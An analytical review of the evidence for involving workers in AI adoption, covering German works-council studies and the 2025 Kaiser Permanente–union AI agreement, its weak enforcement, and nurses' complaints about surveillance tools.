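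The German robot study has the most careful evidence on what happens to workers. Findeisen and colleagues matched production workers in plants that adopted robots with similar workers in plants that did not, and followed both groups through official employment records. They then compared the results for plants with and without works councils. Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer, but only where there was a council. For workers aged 55 and over, a council raised the chance of having any job by about 2 percentage points. Among routine manual workers who stayed, wages were about 3.5 percent higher than they would have been without a council, because councils prevented pay cuts.

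Training also increased in plants with councils. The share of workers who received it was about 5 percentage points higher than in other plants before the robots arrived and nearly 15 points higher during installation. This is close to what Kochan hopes for, since the firms got their technology and existing workers kept their jobs and learned new skills.

Total employment, however, did not differ between the two kinds of plant. Those with councils kept more of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones, so some of the security came from jobs that would otherwise have gone to people outside the plant. The effect on retention also disappeared where labour was scarce, presumably because firms there already had reason to keep their workers.

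German works councils have a good deal of power beyond their say over monitoring systems. They share decisions on matters such as working hours, and if they contest a dismissal, only a labour court can allow it. The results are therefore weak evidence about the advisory task forces that the 2023 paper recommends for firms without a union. Purely advisory bodies have a poor record even on performance. Litwin, reviewing earlier research, reports that groups such as the "quality circles" of the 1980s, which met away from the job to suggest improvements, generally produced weak gains or none.

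### The evidence on generative AI

The 2023 paper cites several productivity studies of generative AI and describes two at length, the experiment with consultants and the one with AI prompts for call-centre workers. Both compare people who had a tool with people who did not, without varying who chose the tool, what problem it addressed, or whether anyone had consulted the staff. They show that generative AI can raise performance, which is necessary for Kochan's proposal to be worthwhile, but they don't test whether worker voice makes a difference. Kochan and his colleagues don't claim that they do. They use the studies to illustrate what the technology can do, and they call for more field experiments of the same quality.

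Worker voice as a route to AI that benefits workers "remains largely unstudied", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*. The project, which runs until September 2028, will combine company records with new surveys of German employers to find out how works councils affect firms' choice and use of AI.

The evidence so far comes mainly from case studies. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a study for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) examined negotiation and consultation over AI in several countries. They found these efforts more effective where employers could not easily opt out, where there was support for collective voice, and where unions looked beyond their own members. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils'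 attempts to influence AI at three German technology companies. Such studies are better suited to showing when workers gain influence than whether that influence improves productivity, and the German study includes no company without a council for comparison.

The MIT working group, led by Armstrong, Shah and Kellogg, interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. The interviews again describe how firms introduced AI, with no comparison group.

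One reason for the lack of evidence may be that employers seldom consult workers. For *AI and the Future of Work*, a student project at Columbia University, De Leon, Griffin and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 40 frontline workers in health care, media, entertainment and education. Employers that introduced AI typically had not asked them first. In an accompanying, unrepresentative survey of just over 80 workers, 40 percent thought their employer would not listen to their concerns. The AI agreement at Kaiser Permanente is an exception, but Kochan's 2026 report on it contains no data on outcomes.

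### Good management, selective reporting and delay

Companies that consult their staff may be better run in other ways. A competent manager is likely to ask for suggestions, but also to train people properly, choose decent software and fix problems quickly, and any of these could produce the pattern in the car plants and nursing homes. Litwin's study partly avoids this problem by covering one region of one organisation, but the clinics still had different managers, and with only one measure of involvement per clinic he could not control for lasting differences between them. In Germany, a plant has a works council only if its employees choose to elect one. Findeisen and colleagues cite an earlier review which concluded that the effects of councils on firms remain an open question because researchers lack cases in which something unrelated to the firm determined whether it got one.

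Successes are also easier to study. Litwin chose Kaiser partly for its history of involving employees. When consultation ends in deadlock, neither the company nor its union has much reason to invite academics in. This is probably a bigger problem for the case studies than for the broader research on participation, which includes many published disappointing results.

Consultation also takes time. A developer told Kochan and colleagues that companies would not wait "another six months" to find out what workers thought. In the earlier customer-service example, if an email tool would save forty teams a total of 400 hours a week, a 26-week delay would lose 10,400 hours. If consultation made the tool 10 percent more useful, the company would gain an extra 40 hours a week and need five years to make up the loss, by which time it would probably have replaced the tool. If the improvement were 50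 percent, roughly what Litwin found for patients' satisfaction, the company would need one year.

The usual reply is that early input avoids expensive mistakes, as it did with Kaiser's scheduling software. Frontline staff pointed out that the organisation could not change systems clinic by clinic, because patients often used several departments and buildings. Kaiser trained all the users first and then switched everything on at once. No one can know what a phased launch would have cost, but asking staff beforehand costs almost nothing, and their warning would have been of little use after the launch. The six-month figure is also an estimate for designing a product with workers. A company buying a finished tool could collect objections from its staff in a few weeks, while its lawyers negotiate the contract.

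The time and money that consultation takes depend heavily on its form, and its benefit depends on how bad the tool would have been without it. Consultation looks most worthwhile where a system affects many departments and is hard to reverse. For a cheap chatbot that a team can drop after a fortnight, letting people try it may be quicker.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

A company with many similar sites could settle a good part of this by drawing lots. Suppose it plans to introduce generative AI in customer service and assigns each site at random to one of three approaches:

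- **Manager-led.** Managers choose the task and the design, and staff get ordinary training.
- **Peer-trained.** Managers choose the task and the design, but colleagues with extra preparation do the training.
- **Worker-led.** Staff help choose the task and the design within the same budget, and their colleagues do the training.

Random assignment would spread good managers evenly across the groups if there were enough sites. Comparing peer-trained and worker-led sites would show whether a say in decisions adds anything to good training, which Litwin's index cannot show. Researchers should measure results from the same date at every site, so that any delay from consultation counts against the worker-led sites. They would need to record how often workers use the tool and for which tasks, how well they resolve customers' problems, how much strain they report, and how many still have jobs after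 two years.

Workers at half of the sites in each group could also receive a guarantee that nobody will lose a job because of the tool. Workers at Kaiser and many in lean car plants had such protection, and it may be what makes people willing to share what they know. If the worker-led sites did better only when they had the guarantee, an employer could not expect the same benefit from consultation alone.

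Forty teams would probably be too few for so many comparisons, so several companies would have to pool their results. The companies that volunteered would also be ones already willing to give workers a say. And because an employer could take that say away after the trial, workers might hold back in ways they would not if a contract or the law guaranteed it.

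## How was the proposal received, and what happened when Kaiser Permanente used it?

Kochan and colleagues formally published *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* in March 2024, and most of the public attention to it came from MIT itself. In August 2024 MIT Sloan issued a press release that turned the argument into five steps for managers, such as aiming AI at tasks that frustrate employees and rewarding staff who contribute ideas. In its examples, which came from unnamed companies, store workers at a large retailer helped design a chatbot for their colleagues, and a training company paid cash bonuses for the best ideas. The release mentions unions only under the fifth step, so it makes the proposal look more voluntary than the paper does.

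Independent comment on the paper appears scarce, and no detailed published critique has surfaced. The trade press has covered the general idea. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, names Kaiser Permanente, HCA and Mayo Clinic as organisations where workers shape AI investments and tool design. But the paper's most important reader was probably Hal Ruddick, executive director of the Alliance of Health Care Unions, whose member unions represent about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Ruddick knew some of the MIT group's work, and he raised AI with Kochan's team at a conference in June 2024, while the Alliance was preparing for contract talks.

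### How the framework reached the bargaining table

Kaiser is a non-profit organisation that insures and treats its 12.9 million members. It has had a formal partnership with many of its unions since 1997. The partnership produced an agreement that protects workers against layoffs. It also created unit-based teams, which are standing groups of workers, managers and often clinicians in one department who meet to improve how work is done. In 2018 the partnership unions split into the Alliance and the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which now negotiate separately.

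In autumn 2024 Ruddick invited Kochan to speak to the Alliance's executive board. Kochan suggested that the two sides set up a joint subgroup on AI and consider using the four phases as a framework. He gave the same presentation in December to a committee of Kaiser managers and union leaders, and the parties then agreed to form the subgroup. In February 2025 he spoke again at a conference of about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders, where he also helped run two workshops. Some participants feared that AI would take their jobs, while others were already using it at work.

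The subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in all. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before the two look for solutions together. The facilitators gave the example of two people who are stuck because both demand the same orange. If they say why they want it, they may find a way to satisfy both.

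Outside speakers and Kaiser's own experts briefed the group. Daniel Yang, the Kaiser vice president in charge of AI, told them to define a problem before choosing a solution. Members used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests into categories, and one small group had a chatbot write a poem about AI in health care.

### What the researchers could see

By the time bargaining began, Kochan's team had switched from advising to observing. A Kaiser vice president set out the terms in an email on 9 April 2025. The researchers could not comment publicly before a settlement, and they had to let both sides review a draft and suggest changes. They could sit in on a caucus, a private meeting of one side, only if its leader approved. They attended only union caucuses. At both sides' request, Kochan gave his presentation again for subgroup members who had missed it.

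Kochan had presented his four phases to the negotiators several times, so the eventual agreement's resemblance to them is not independent support for them. The parties' review of the draft is a smaller concern, because they could suggest changes but not block publication, and neither Kaiser nor the Alliance is among the funders listed in MIT IWER's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI in Healthcare*.

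The closed caucuses leave a bigger gap in the Kaiser report. Kochan and colleagues can describe in detail what people said in joint sessions, because at least two researchers attended each session they observed and the team compared interpretations every evening. But they had to infer some of management's reasons, and they label those passages as tentative. Some managers told them privately that existing joint committees produced little of value, an objection that hardly came up in the open discussions.

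Kochan and colleagues also conclude that traditional bargaining could not have achieved the same result. But they had no second negotiation to compare with this one, and Hollywood's writers won binding terms on AI through a strike. Interest-based bargaining may well have been better for designing a consultation system, but the Kaiser report doesn't show it was the only way.

### The dispute over "inception"

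Both sides agreed that workers should be involved early, but they disagreed about what "early" meant. Union representatives wanted involvement "at inception", meaning that workers would help define the problem and assess possible solutions. Managers often accepted this in principle, but some thought the earliest realistic point was the start of rollout planning, when Kaiser would normally have already chosen the tool.

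Managers most often cited speed. They also said that purchases involve confidential and financial information, that judging some products takes specialist knowledge, and that Kaiser's regions and departments make many technology decisions separately. Some management members of the subgroup did not know how those decisions were made, and few made such decisions themselves.

One manager raised a more practical objection, that a contractual promise of involvement "at inception" would lead to grievances because nobody could say when inception was. For example, a department head might see a transcription tool demonstrated in January, try it with three colleagues in March and ask for money to buy it in June. The union could then argue that Kaiser should have involved it in January, while Kaiser could argue for June. The objection is fair, but a contract could address it by naming a definite event,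 such as the first request for funds or the first trial with patients' data.

The union side replied that early involvement saves time. Its members described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking workers about them, and cases in which managers had asked for comments but left them out of the final product. They also asked for an inventory of the AI already in use, and managers answered that compiling one might not be feasible. If Kaiser can't list the systems it has, it would also struggle to tell a union about each new one at the start.

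The subgroup considered several ways round the problem. Union members proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected on grounds of confidentiality and expertise. The subgroup also considered assigning AI issues to a joint task force on affordability, which participants thought had worked well, but decided that the task force's agenda was already too full. Kochan's team also worried that treating AI as a way to save money would favour tools that displace workers, though they did not hear anyone in the subgroup raise this concern.

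### What Kaiser and the unions agreed

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions settled the AI terms on 22 August 2025. Their *AI and Technology* (2025) states that employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. It does not use the word "inception", and it promises workers some input without guaranteeing it at any particular stage.

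The agreement sets up a national task force with five labour and five management members, who should include senior leaders. The task force covers initiatives that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, though its members may agree to take on other large projects. They will share information about planned technology, advise on training and communication, and make recommendations. Either side can raise the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline. The agreement does not require Kaiser to follow the recommendations or explain why it rejects them, and it gives the unions no veto.

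Kaiser's 3,500-plus unit-based teams are to receive training in innovation and suggest uses for AI. The UBT Tracker, Kaiser's database of team projects, is to record ideas as well as approved projects, so that a team in Oregon can see what one in Georgia has tried. The regional councils that run the partnership had until 1 April 2026 to decide who would support the teams and review their ideas.

The route from a team's idea to a working tool is still unclear. If nurses and clerks in one clinic want software that drafts replies to patients' routine messages, they can enter the idea in the tracker, and somebody in the region should review it. But the agreement does not name anyone who must reply to them or pay for a trial, and a project in one clinic falls outside the task force's normal scope. The subgroup had considered using the regional councils as a link between the teams and the task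 force, but members thought the councils were overloaded and too different from one another. The subgroup left the matter to the task force.

Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance. Disputes over this duty are handled under the local contract. Kaiser doesn't need the union's consent, and the duty doesn't cover monitoring systems already in use.

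The subgroup also argued about whether workers could override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions. The unions, which also represent many unlicensed workers, wanted those workers' judgement protected too. Under the final wording, AI shall support both "clinical judgment and professional practice", and people should be able to check its output and step in "as appropriate". The phrase "professional practice" was meant to cover non-clinical staff. The agreement does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

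For the fourth phase, fair transition, the agreement mostly refers to existing protections, including the one against layoffs. Kochan and colleagues think this is why the subgroup said little about job security. Some workers outside the subgroup wanted more protection. *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that members of an Alliance union marched outside a Honolulu hospital in August 2025, during negotiations over the national contract.

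The two sides have described the agreement more generously than its wording supports. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' summary for members, *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026), lists guardrails against bias and "unaccountable monitoring", and a voice for front-line workers "at every stage". Kochan and colleagues call the agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major health-care employer and its unions to bring worker voice into all phases of AI decisions. That sentence comes from their executive summary, which they edited from a first draft by the AI model Claude. But in the body of the Kaiser report, they write that the agreement's statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

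Their more cautious reading fits the text better. For example, the agreement calls it "essential" to avoid discrimination but does not require a system to be tested for bias before Kaiser uses it. The unions still have some other leverage, because discussion in the task force does not replace Kaiser's duty to notify and bargain with them locally.

### Strikes and separate contracts

The AI terms were settled long before the rest of the contract. The national agreement expired on 30 September 2025 with no deal on pay, and the Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October. The largest of them, which represents about 31,000 nurses and other professionals in California and Hawaii, began an open-ended strike on 26 January 2026 (KFSN, *Strike begins at Kaiser Permanente as union agrees to resume talks*, 2026). That strike lasted about four weeks. Kaiser meanwhile abandoned national bargaining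 and moved the unresolved issues to local negotiations. It also sued the Alliance and its member unions.

The unions eventually accepted the 21.5 percent pay rise that Kaiser had first offered in October. On 16 April 2026, Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced that workers had ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 employees. The AI terms stayed the same throughout, which suggests neither side regretted them. It may also mean that Kaiser gave up little by agreeing to them, since they mainly commit it to sharing information and listening.

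Accounts differ on where the AI terms now appear. Kochan and colleagues write that the parties added them to each local contract. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that the terms would go into a separate national document, the Partnership Addendum. The union's account is probably right, because the union was explaining the deal to members who were about to vote on it, and because its account matches the memorandum Kaiser had proposed.

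The difference affects both enforcement and duration. OFNHP said that pay, benefits and working conditions would move into local contracts, where members can file grievances if Kaiser breaks the terms. Partnership issues, which the law does not require Kaiser to negotiate, would go into the addendum. Members would therefore be unable to use the local grievance procedure to enforce the AI terms, except for the duty to give notice of monitoring.

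Under Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), the draft memorandum for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, the addendum would initially run until 31 December 2026, while the local contracts would last until June 2029. OFNHP reported that the deal had the same structure across the Alliance. If Kaiser and the unions can't agree on a new term, the addendum would last as long as the underlying partnership agreement. Talks on how to "reconstitute" that partnership are due to finish by the same December date, unless the two sides extend them. The AI terms could therefore continue into January, but their future depends on a relationship that has just been through what Kochan and colleagues call its most bitter breakdown.

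### Does the task force exist?

Kaiser and the Alliance promised to establish the task force within 120 days of ratification, which puts the deadline in mid-August 2026, counting from Kaiser's announcement in April. Neither side appears to have announced the task force's members, a first meeting or a recommendation. It may have met privately, as joint committees often do, but there is no public confirmation that it exists.

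In the July report, Kochan and colleagues still treat the launch as a future step. They urge Kaiser to appoint the executives who choose and pay for technology, and note that the parties have not decided whether to include leaders from the Coalition, whose members will use many of the same systems. They also write that each region needs to assign a group to handle the teams' ideas "quickly". The deadline for regional councils to assign similar duties had been in April, three months earlier.

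MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in September, describes the arrangement in the past tense. Its opening summary says that a senior task force "set enterprise-wide AI strategy" while thousands of teams identified problems for AI to solve. The report that the article summarises documents neither activity. It covers a negotiation and its aftermath, and gives no example of a tool that Kaiser chose, changed or rejected because of the agreement.

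### The call-centre nurses

In July 2026, the month of the Kaiser report, The Markup's investigation *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) gave a much less harmonious picture of technology at Kaiser. Seven current and former nurses who advise patients by phone described close surveillance. They said that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that software made daily predictions about whether they were being unproductive. One nurse said she had held back from comforting a woman newly diagnosed with terminal cancer because she feared a lower score.

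In summer 2024 Kaiser also began testing an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. Nurses petitioned for more transparency and a say in its use. The test ended that November, although managers told union representatives it might return. Kaiser replied that it does not use average call length to assess performance and that people oversee the tools in its call centres, but it declined to answer questions about the empathy tool. Seven accounts are too few to show how common the problem is, and a public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints to the state regulator about call times.

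These nurses belong to the California Nurses Association, which represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses, around 1,000 of them in call centres. The union isn't part of the Alliance, and the AI agreement doesn't cover its members. It has also long stayed out of the wider partnership, according to the Labor Management Partnership's *Leading Change Together*, an older account of the partnership. The complaints are therefore not evidence that the agreement has failed. The empathy test also ended months before the subgroup first met.

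The agreement might have made little difference. If Kaiser introduced the same tool for Alliance members today, it would have to inform their union, and the task force could discuss it, but Kaiser could still go ahead. The nurses' association already has a contractual right to notice of new technology, but it told The Markup that it does not always receive that notice. It asks members to report unfamiliar systems so that it can keep its own list. Kaiser declined to give reporters such a list, and its managers had earlier resisted compiling one for the subgroup.

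The association has also had some success by opposing particular tools. The Markup reports that the association stopped a trial that would have used cameras to replace nurses who sit with confused patients. Its members were still campaigning in the autumn. On 1 September, Vinasco (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* that they planned to picket across California over staffing and AI protections. Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California have a separate union, which rejected the company's proposal on AI in June. The talks then went to mediation, according to *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026), a message from two Kaiser personnel executives.

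The Coalition is more comparable to the Alliance, because its unions belong to the partnership. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiologist, sits on a Coalition committee that discusses AI. Even so, the Coalition told The Markup that management too often introduces AI into people's work without notifying them or getting their input. The Coalition now also asks front-line workers to report any new system they see.
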